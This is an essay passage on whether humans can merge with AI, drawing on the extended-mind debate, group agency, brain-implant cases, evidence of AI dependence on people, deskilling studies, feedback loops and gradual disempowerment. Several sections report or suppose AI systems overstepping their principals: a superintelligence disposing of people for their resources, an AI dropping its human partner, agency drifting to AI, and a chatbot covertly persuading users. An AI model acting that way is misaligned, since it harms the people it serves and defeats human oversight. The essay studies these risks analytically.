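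Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, an article that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses were still useful, and others had owners who loved them. They conclude that a superintelligent AI would likewise keep people only if they were useful to it or it loved them. They think people won't be useful enough to keep, because such an AI could always find a better use for the matter and energy that people consume.

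Their companion article *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* adds evidence from present-day AI. A person and a chess program together play better than the person alone but worse than the program alone, and doctors who work with AI often diagnose less accurately than the AI does by itself. AI also would not need people for their different points of view, since it could design a far wider variety of minds.

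Chess is a favourable case for this argument because the whole task takes place inside a computer. Repairing a pump in a flooded basement is physical work, and people may remain useful for such work long after AI has overtaken them at thinking. Whether they do depends on how quickly robots improve, and Butler foresaw that people would be eager to build machines that could build machines.

A better reply from economists is that people do not have to be the best at anything to be worth trading with. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can design 100 parts or repair 10 machines, while a person can design 1 part or repair 1 machine. The AI is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to repair one machine it could design 10 parts, while the person could design only 1. If the AI gives the person 5 designs for each repair, the trade leaves the AI 5 designs better off and the person 4 better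 off. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817 with the example of English cloth and Portuguese wine.

So even if AI would do every job better than humans, it doesn't follow that it would have no use for them. But the principle of comparative advantage has limits, and they matter more for AI than for Portugal in Ricardo's example.

In Ricardo's argument, the two trading partners are fixed, but people can copy AI systems, and in this scenario the systems can copy themselves. Suppose the energy and land needed to support one person could instead run one more copy of the AI. The person repairs one machine an hour, and the extra copy would repair ten. Whoever controls these resources then gets more by running the copy, even though trading with the person is better than leaving them idle. This is roughly what happened to horses, which could still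 pull carts after lorries arrived, but in most places their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

Dealing with people also takes time. In the example, the AI gains 5 designs from each repair it hands over, which it could produce itself in three minutes. If explaining the job and checking the result takes longer than that, the AI is better off doing the repair itself. The faster AI becomes, the less time it can spend on instructions before handing over the repair stops being worthwhile.

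The theory of comparative advantage also assumes that neither side can simply take what it wants. Trade between countries makes both richer, but a country strong enough to seize its neighbour's land might gain more by doing that. The theory implies that peaceful exchange is better than no contact, but the danger is that a much stronger partner would have other choices.

People could avoid these problems if they owned the land, the power stations and the chips, and if AI systems respected their ownership. They could then live very well on the rent, even if their own work was worth nothing. But AI's need for their work would no longer protect them, so they would depend on AI continuing to obey property law.

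## Whether a person joined to an AI is one agent

Many people who want to merge with AI seem to be hoping for merged agency, in which a human and an AI together count as one agent with shared aims and responsibility. The person would then not need property law or a contract for protection from the AI. A fast connection would not be enough to create a single agent, since two people can talk all day and remain separate agents. Shared descent would not be enough either, because selection can act on a human and an AI as a unit even if they do not think as one.

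### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a mind can include things outside the head comes from *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998). The paper begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape by 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often turn it on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If an implant turned the shape inside the player's skull, we would probably call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside.

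Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, if he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief with the same brain. The philosopher Brie Gertler regards the extension to beliefs as more contentious than the argument about thinking.

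Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook part of his mind:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure about the fourth condition, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. They also do not require perfect access, since Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep, just as Otto can't read his notebook in the shower.

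### An assistant that someone else can change

Someone who uses an AI assistant all day could easily meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because AI systems sometimes make things up and sensible users check important answers. A user who trusts the answers without checking therefore comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful user does.

The assistant meets the fourth condition in some uses but not in others. If you told it your sister's birthday last year and ask for it today, it works much like Otto's notebook. But if you ask whether to sell your house, it gives an answer you have never considered, let alone accepted, so it is more like an adviser.

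Otto also writes his own notebook, whereas a company can rewrite an assistant. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, imagines "Cloud-Otto", who keeps his beliefs, desires and plans in an online store that he reads through his phone. Clark and Chalmers do not say whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly added to his notebook. They do argue that the mere possibility of tampering is not a problem, since a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. But such surgery is rare, whereas companies often update their software.

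Suppose an update makes Cloud-Otto's assistant recommend a bank that has paid to be recommended. He relies on the assistant, can reach it easily and accepts what it tells him, so by the first three conditions he now believes that this bank is the best, although he has never thought about it. Only the fourth condition rules this out. That condition may be optional for a notebook, but it is hard to drop for an AI system that other people control.

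Cassinadri would give the biological person priority. The law would first protect people from harmful manipulation by their own devices, and then protect the devices from outsiders. This rule is sensible, but it treats the person and the device as possible opponents, and we don't normally think of the parts of one agent that way.

### Coupled to a mind or part of it

The standard objection to the extended mind theory is that being connected to a thinker does not make something part of the thinker's mind. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa mocked the theory by asking why a pencil thought that two and two make four, and answering that it was connected to a mathematician.

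Clark replied that a single neuron does not think that two and two make four either. He claims only that the right kind of coupling can make a pencil part of a larger system that thinks, not that the pencil itself becomes a thinker. Adams and Aizawa also argued that marks on paper have meaning only because people give it to them, unlike the brain's own representations. Clark answered that people can picture a diagram whose meaning comes from convention, and that this still counts as thinking.

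Clark seems to have the stronger argument about pencils, although his reply leaves open which couplings are of the right kind. AI raises a different difficulty because an AI system can work through a long problem by itself. This makes it more plausible that the system thinks than that a pencil does, but it also makes the thinking harder to attribute to the user. Clark and Chalmers accept that a spouse, a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs. But that accountant is still a separate agent, who can resign or steal from the client. So even if an AI assistant is part of your extended mind, it does not follow that you and it are one agent.

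Clark has continued to apply these ideas to AI. *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024) compares chatbots with human brains, and *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems from whatever was at hand. Clark also wants people to get better at judging when to trust AI. That fits poorly with the condition that information be accepted automatically, but people do not trust every memory either, so a user who has learned which of an assistant's answers to doubt may be treating it much like a memory.

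### Consistency, aims and responsibility

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group, such as a company or a court, is an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are, aims for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Its judgements must also be reasonably consistent, because nobody can act on a decision both to sign a contract and not to sign it.

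A group can fail this test even when every member passes it. In an example List and Pettit take from legal theory, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade a certain act and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
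| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for liability yet rejects liability. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives all members equal weight and treats all questions alike.

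The court can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the third answer from them. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have judgements of its own, which nobody could predict just by counting the members' opinions on each question.

A person and an AI system are a group of two, so when they disagree there is no majority. One of them could have the final say on everything, but then the pair's judgements are just that partner's. Or they could divide the questions, with the person deciding what to do and the AI establishing the facts. Suppose a woman decides to spend no more than £300,000 on a flat, and to buy a particular one. Her AI system works out that this flat will cost £320,000 with repairs. Both have kept to their own questions, but the pair's three judgements are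 inconsistent. To act as one agent, the pair needs a regular way to notice such conflicts and revise one of the judgements.

Shared aims may be harder to achieve than consistency. If a company designs an assistant to keep people subscribed and a user wants to spend less time on their phone, the assistant and the user could agree about every fact and still work against each other.

Responsibility is harder still. List and Pettit think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls what it does. A human-AI pair might well meet all three conditions. But if the AI also serves millions of other people, a court that punished the pair would in practice punish the human.

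*Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* (2025) proposes basing responsibility for actions taken through implants mainly on what the user intended. This works well for a paralysed man who moves a chess piece on a screen by thinking. It is less helpful if someone asks an AI agent to cut the household bills and it cancels the fire insurance, because the person intended to save money but not to lose the insurance.

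Even if a pair passed all these tests, merging might not make AI as safe as some people hope. A company is a group agent, but its members remain agents, and it can dismiss them. An AI system could likewise form a group agent with a person and later decide to do without them.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

A more radical merge would replace the person's brain with AI components, leaving only one agent. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that the person might not survive the replacement.

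Schneider illustrates the danger with a science-fiction story by Greg Egan. In the story, people have a tiny computer called the jewel put in their heads, where it learns to imitate the brain perfectly. When they grow up, surgeons remove the brain and the jewel takes over. While both are running, the brain is the person and the jewel is an imitation. Schneider finds it hard to see how destroying the brain could turn the imitation into the person. The operation looks more like a death that nobody notices, and she suspects that replacing the brain bit by bit would have the same result more slowly.

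She mainly argues against the view that a person is a pattern of information that could run on any suitable hardware. If two computers ran your pattern at once, each would have an equal claim to be you, but they could not both be you, because there are two of them. Hendrycks avoids this problem by treating identity as a matter of degree, but this leaves no definite answer to who survives.

Chalmers gave a well-known argument on the other side in 2010. In his example, doctors replace 1% of a man's brain every month with parts that do the same job. It is hard to believe that he stops existing in any one month, when 99% of his brain is untouched that month and he notices no difference. If he survives each replacement, he still exists after a hundred months, when none of his original brain is left. Philosophers who base identity on psychological continuity would add that his memories, plans and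 character continue without a break, and that it does not matter what physical material supports them.

Arguments from small steps can mislead, since losing one hair never makes anyone bald but losing enough of them does. Chalmers's argument also assumes that the new parts do the same job as the old ones, but people who merge with AI to keep up with it want parts that work better. Suppose that each month 1% of a person's remaining original memories, values and habits is replaced. The person changes only slightly each month, but less than half of the original is left after 69 months and only 37% after 100.

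Growing up changes people at least as much, and we do not usually think of it as dying. But people grow up largely through their own experiences and choices, while a developer might choose what goes into an artificial replacement. This seems a better reason for caution than Schneider's argument, partly because no experiment could settle whether she is right, since a perfect copy would sincerely report that it had survived either way.

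### A patient who lost part of herself

One real case somewhat resembles these thought experiments. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with lifelong epilepsy, was 49 when a surgeon gave her an experimental implant made by the Seattle company NeuroVista. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a magazine report about her, she was one of fifteen patients in the device's first human trial. The implant read her brain activity, and software used the readings to warn her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medication in time.

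*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with a woman who had a NeuroVista implant for her seizures. She felt that she had become one with the device and that it made her more capable. Then NeuroVista ran out of money, and she had to have the implant removed against her will. Her seizures returned, and she described a lasting sense that she had lost part of herself. As far as Gilbert and colleagues know, nobody had reported such a case before. They argue that the company had helped to create a new person, and that this person ceased to exist when the device was removed.

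That claim is doubtful if taken literally. Leggett could remember her life before, during and after the implant, so on a theory of psychological continuity she was the same person throughout. But the harm to her was real on any theory of identity. Cassinadri distinguishes four harms: the return of her seizures, her distress, the damage to her sense of who she was, and the loss of her new ability to plan her life.

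The device also did very little of what people usually mean by thinking. It worked as an alarm, and Leggett decided what to do about each warning. A person can therefore feel strongly united with a machine without much cognitive integration, so that feeling would be weak evidence that a person and an AI system had become one agent.

Cassinadri and Ienca argue that the organisations behind such trials have a strong moral duty to maintain devices that support people's minds. The same reasoning could apply, though less strongly, to a company that shuts down an AI assistant that someone has relied on for years. Keeping every old model running forever would be expensive, but the company could let users take their records elsewhere at little cost.

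Participants in such trials may agree beforehand to have their implants removed later. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, doubt that this consent should settle the matter, because nobody can know in advance what it is like to live with a device and then lose it. They want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study and having the device removed as separate decisions, though they do not regard the original consent as invalid.

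### What other implant users report

A second patient in the NeuroVista trial had nearly the opposite experience. She had never thought of herself as epileptic, and the warnings made her feel powerless and sick all the time. Cassinadri concludes that a device closely connected to the brain is part of the user's self only if she experiences it as her own and can judge whether it serves her aims.

Researchers interviewed six of the trial's patients and concluded that only these two women had experienced a change in their sense of self, according to *Narrative Devices*, a later analysis of the interviews. Four of the six, including Leggett, felt more in control of their lives. Another epilepsy implant goes further and stimulates the brain automatically, yet Neuroscience News' *Epilepsy Brain Implant Does Not Transform Patients’ Sense of Self or Personality* reports a study that found no change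 in its users' sense of self.

Implants that produce movement raise the more direct question of whether users feel that they are the ones moving. Zhao and Lin mention a user who stopped saying "I move the robotic arm" and began to say "I moved my arm". *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) describes experiments in which a paralysed man's implant read his attempts to move his hand and stimulated the muscles to carry them out. Activity in his motor cortex reflected whether the feedback matched the movement he intended, and varied with his ratings of how far he had caused the movement himself.

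Users feel less in control when a device works badly. All seven users of a scalp headset in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025) reported only partial or low control, and some gave the computer part of the credit. Gilbert has quoted an implant user who, after an unexpected result, could not tell whether he or the computer had made the mistake. People can hardly be held responsible for errors that they cannot tell apart from a machine's.

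All this evidence is thin. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reviewed 77 publications and classed 65 as opinion or commentary. Ten were interview studies, and only two contained quantitative data. People can also feel in control when they are not. Someone who accepts an AI system's suggestion may feel that they came up with it, and a smoother connection would probably strengthen that feeling whether or not it was accurate.

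### Correction in both directions

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that a joint mind requires each side to correct the other. In their proposal, people set goals, interpret the context and make value judgements, AI finds patterns and explores possibilities, and each limits what the other can do. They call this cognitive co-regulation and think AI safety should depend on designing the whole human-AI system well rather than constraining the AI from outside.

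Their main worry is cognitive surrender, when people stop evaluating what AI tells them and hand over their authority to judge. Someone can do this while keeping nominal control. AI may also choose which options a person sees, and the person can't correct that choice if they don't know it was made.

How often a person overrules an AI system does not show whether they are correcting its mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two people each reject 50. Ana rejects 40 of the wrong ones and 10 good ones. Ben rejects 50 at random, so he catches only two or three of the wrong ones.

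Gutoreva and colleagues recognise this difference between how often people rely on AI and how well they choose when to do so. But their proposed measures of coupling between a person and an AI system would not capture it. One is the statistical dependence between the two sets of decisions, which would be very high for someone who copied every recommendation. The other is how often the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions, which is the same for Ana and Ben. A better test would be to plant known errors and see who finds them.

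They also answer several objections. One is that AI has no real intentions and so cannot be a partner in thinking. They reply that they are concerned with how the combination functions, not with what AI is like inside. Another is that people and AI adapt too differently, and at too different a speed, to truly coordinate. They reply that people often coordinate well despite contributing very unequally. They admit that nobody has directly tested their framework.

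A third objection is that good supervision would be enough. They reply that AI changes the thinking people use to supervise it, so supervision can fail without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to study the pair as a whole, but outside constraints are still needed. A user and an assistant may correct each other perfectly until the company suddenly changes the assistant, and only something outside the pair, such as a law or an independent test, could prevent that.

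### When the AI does nearly all the thinking

If AI keeps improving, the human share of a joint mind's work will shrink. Estep argues in *Instrumental succession* (2026) that agency could pass gradually, and perhaps completely, from people to AI without any AI system wanting it. People protect their AI systems, improve them and supply them with resources because this serves human goals, and they let the systems make more and more of the decisions. Estep recommends continuing to merge with AI as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. But merging would not stop this transfer if agency passed from the human to the AI within the merged pair.

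At that point it becomes unclear who is extending whom. Imagine an AI system that runs a man's affairs and always consults him when his tastes are relevant. It can reach him easily and accepts his answers automatically. By Clark and Chalmers's first three conditions, the man is part of the AI's extended mind, just as a notebook is part of its owner's mind in their example.

A person can do little of the thinking and still take part in a decision. A taxi passenger may know nothing about the route and still decide where the car goes. British monarchs formally approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708, and nobody would explain what a law says by what the monarch wanted. A person joined to an AI system is like the passenger if wanting something else would have changed the outcome, and if they understand enough to notice when they are not getting what they want. If they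 approve whatever the AI proposes, they are more like the monarch.

This test assumes that people's wishes are their own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, use "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person intends and what an outside tool contributes. A writer may begin a sentence without knowing how it will end, accept the ending an AI system offers, and then feel they had meant it all along. If the same thing happened with careers, friendships and votes, people could get exactly what they wanted even though the AI had chosen most of it. They could check whether a wish was their own by forming a view before asking the AI, but only while they were still able to form one without it.

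## Who depends on whom today: evidence from AI use and AI development

Researchers have studied how far humans and AI depend on each other by separating them on a small scale, since nobody can separate them completely. They have watched doctors and students who were used to AI work without it, and they have given AI systems research projects to finish without people. At the end of 2026, AI could not last long without people and most people could manage without it, but both of these things are changing.

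### How much of AI development people still do

AI now writes most of the new code at some AI companies. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, and that human developers review the AI-generated code.

People still do more than review AI's work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and found that people were still involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

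That figure is a share of changes, and a change counts as steered whether the developer redirected the AI with one sentence or spent a day on it. If all changes used to take equally long, and AI now made 12% of them instantly while people spent as long as ever on the rest, the work would go 1.14 times as fast. If AI also halved the time people spent on the other 88%, it would go 2.3 times as fast. The 88% figure is therefore consistent with either a small or a large speed-up, but Google's separate finding about its overall pace points to a small one.

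Evidence from outside the AI companies is similar. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents significantly increased how much code developers produced, but not how much software the firms released. The site's editor filed the story under "human review bottleneck".

In November 2026 DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report on speed, but easier to reconcile with it on dependence, because the term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so scientists are still involved.

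Anthropic seems to be further along. METR spent months examining the company's internal data, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its conclusions. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

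Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even a doubling of speed would not show that AI can do without people, because a tool can greatly increase a person's output and still need that person to operate it. Tests of what AI can finish alone are more relevant. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of task they can complete at that rate doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold each year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled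 people who tried them.

Most of these are tasks a computer can mark, and work inside companies is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's method with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, and Naam's ratios imply in-house figures of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Some of the gap may not be real, because actual workloads include tasks nobody could complete, an objection Naam addresses. Anthropic's models may also do better than either company's, but a gap this large is difficult to explain away entirely.

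AI does worst when it has to decide what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. They chose a training technique in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published it, and the models had never seen it. Owen and Bye then asked AI agents to invent any method that would improve performance as much. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best result achieved 15% of the gain. The test covered only one technique, and a human team given the same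 budget and a random starting point might well have failed too. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that people have become optional in AI research.

### Chips, power and repairs

An AI system that did all its own research would still run on machines that people build and maintain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, reports that training the company's largest model on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Hardware faults caused most of the stoppages. Software restarted the job almost every time, and only three needed significant manual work.

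Restarting a job on spare chips does not repair the broken ones, so the cluster is less independent than it first appears. If every stoppage had destroyed one chip and nobody had replaced any, the cluster would have lost about a sixth of its chips in a year. It could have kept running with fewer chips for a good while if it had electricity. But backup generators typically hold enough fuel for a few days at most, and the grid needs engineers to run it and crews to repair it after storms.

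Making new chips takes even more people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has over 80,000 employees and relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Robots do much of the handling in a chip factory, but people install the equipment, find out why batches fail and repair the robots.

Running many agents at once does not make AI much safer from such failures. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematics problem in September 2026, and a single power failure might have stopped them all.

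### Whether people still improve on AI

People would have a more secure place if they could still improve AI's work after AI had overtaken them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. Combinations tended to beat the better partner when that was the person and to do worse when it was the AI. They also tended to do worse than the better partner on decisions, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

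Those experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them tested AI that is now obsolete. The average is of historical interest, but the pattern behind it is more worrying now because AI has since come to outperform people at many more tasks.

Later medical studies have had mixed results. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some had a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people without them. Chatbot users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion when the chatbot offered it.

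Zöller and colleagues (2025) got a much better result in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, without asking anyone to talk to a chatbot. They took over 2,000 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed, got diagnoses from five language models, and combined the answers statistically. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models because doctors and models made different mistakes, and doctors often had the right diagnosis when the models missed it.

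A simple model shows why a crowd of doctors can help where one person does not. Take a yes-or-no question, and suppose that advisers make their mistakes independently. The most accurate rule gives an adviser who is right with probability *p* the weight

log(p/(1 − p))

and goes with the side that has more weight. An AI system that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a person who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One person should therefore never overrule the AI, and neither should two. Three people who agree should, since their weights add up to 2.54. This raises accuracy from 90% to 91%.

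If the AI improves to 95%, four people must agree to overrule it. At 99% the number rises to six, and at 99.9% to nine. People still know something that the AI does not, but using that knowledge soon takes more effort than it is worth. The model understates people's usefulness because it gives a person the same weight in every case. Someone who can tell which cases they are sure about could usefully overrule a better adviser now and then.

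In chess, human help once made computers stronger, but it now seems to add little. Garry Kasparov promoted games between human-computer pairs in 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers because they were better at deciding when to trust which program. Programs then improved until people had hardly anything left to correct. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* treats it as settled that pairs are now worse than AI alone, but cites no study. Correspondence players are allowed to use programs and take days over a move, and nearly all their games at the highest level now end in draws, so it is hard to show that people still add anything.

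Partnership between humans and computers in chess was useful for perhaps fifteen years. It could stay useful for longer in research, where people have to decide what counts as success, and METR's experiment with AI-designed tests suggests that AI is still poor at this. Human-AI teams do well today, but this doesn't show that the partnership will last, because they also did well at chess in 2005.

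### Skills people lose and skills they never learn

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, but doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

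That is about a fifth fewer, even though each doctor had done thousands of colonoscopies. The drop is surprisingly large for so short a time, which is a reason for caution. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random. The doctors may have become busier, or the patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

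Randomised experiments have mostly studied people who were learning something new. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish secondary school. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. A second group used a chatbot that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers. They did 127% better than the students without a chatbot on the practice problems, and about the same on the exam.

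Adults can also learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who did not. The assistant did not reliably make them faster. Programmers who asked it to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code.

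In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This is weaker evidence of an effect on memory than the headlines suggested, since people can be expected to forget sentences they did not write.

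Only the colonoscopy study concerns an established skill. The others show people failing to acquire one, which may matter more in the long run. A doctor who has got rusty can practise again, but a profession whose newest members never learned to work without AI has nobody to teach them. None of the studies followed people for years, so they do not show how permanent the losses are. The Turkish experiment suggests that these effects depend heavily on product design, and an assistant that withholds answers will probably be harder to sell.

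In *Becoming human in the age of AI*, Högberg (2026) points out that the earliest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old and that no human society could survive without technology. He rejects the popular notion that we have a fixed "Stone Age brain", citing evidence that the human capacity for attention kept evolving until about 100,000 years ago. He concludes that we are well prepared to evolve with AI. The article is a theoretical essay with no new data, and a capacity to adapt is not entirely reassuring, because adapting to a tool can include losing the ability to do without it. Högberg himself asks how people can recognise that they have handed over something they should have kept. One practical way, illustrated by the Polish clinics, is to keep doing some of the work without AI and count the results.

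### Feedback loops and persuasion

AI can also change what people want and believe. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi et al., 2025) describes a loop that already runs through social media, online shops and navigation apps. People make choices, the choices become training data, and the resulting system influences their next choices. The loop can cause harm even when each step is harmless. If a navigation app sends every driver down the same quiet road, the road becomes busy, and that traffic becomes part of the data for the next recommendation.

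In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot created such a loop in the laboratory. People looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether they were more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, although the correct answers were evenly split. An AI system trained on their judgements chose "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw that system's answers also became more likely to choose "sad". Accurate AI, by contrast, improved people's judgements.

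The AI system turned a lean of 3 points into one of 15, so it multiplied the bias by five. Suppose this happened repeatedly, with each new AI system learning from people who had used the last one. Let *b* be people's lean at the start, *k* the amplification and *w* the weight people give to the AI's opinion. The lean then settles at

(1 − w)b/(1 − wk)

With *b* at 3 and *k* at 5, people who give the AI a weight of 10% end up with a lean of 5.4 points. At 15%, the lean is 10.2 points. At 20%, it does not settle but keeps growing until nearly every face looks sad. As in the model of mutualism, the loop is stable only while the product of the two influences is less than one. Real loops include other factors, such as people who notice that the AI is wrong, but a modest increase in trust can still make the lean much larger.

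Deliberate persuasion seems to be less powerful when it is hidden. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

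The first number should reassure anyone who fears that a company could quietly change how a country votes, but it covers only one policy over two months, and a one-point shift can decide a close election. The second number is less reassuring. People can apparently resist a chatbot that occasionally inserts an argument, but they are quite willing to change their minds when they choose to hear its case. A population that depended on AI would ask for its views more often.

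The experiment also does not test the loop that Pedreschi and colleagues describe. A recommendation system can affect users without presenting arguments, by influencing which opinions, songs or people they come across.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence as a group even if each of them kept their skills and opinions, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

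If AI can do all these jobs more cheaply, each institution can gradually stop relying on people and still function. Suppose, for example, that a government raises £100 in tax, £80 of it from wages. If a policy makes its citizens 10% less productive, the government loses £8 in revenue. If AI companies come to pay most of the tax and only £10 comes from wages, the same policy loses it £1. The government then has less financial reason to look after its citizens, even if it is no crueller than before. Countries that rely on oil revenue have often had a similar problem.

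Losses in one area also make losses in another harder to resist. Companies that earn more without workers have more money for lobbying, and a government that needs workers less has less reason to turn the lobbyists away. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, because the owners would be competing with one another.

Critics dispute that last claim most. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied on the forum LessWrong in 2025 that such an outcome is implausible if developers can make AI follow its users' intentions at little extra cost. People with loyal and very capable AI advisers could ask where things were heading, find out that they were about to lose control, and get help to prevent it.

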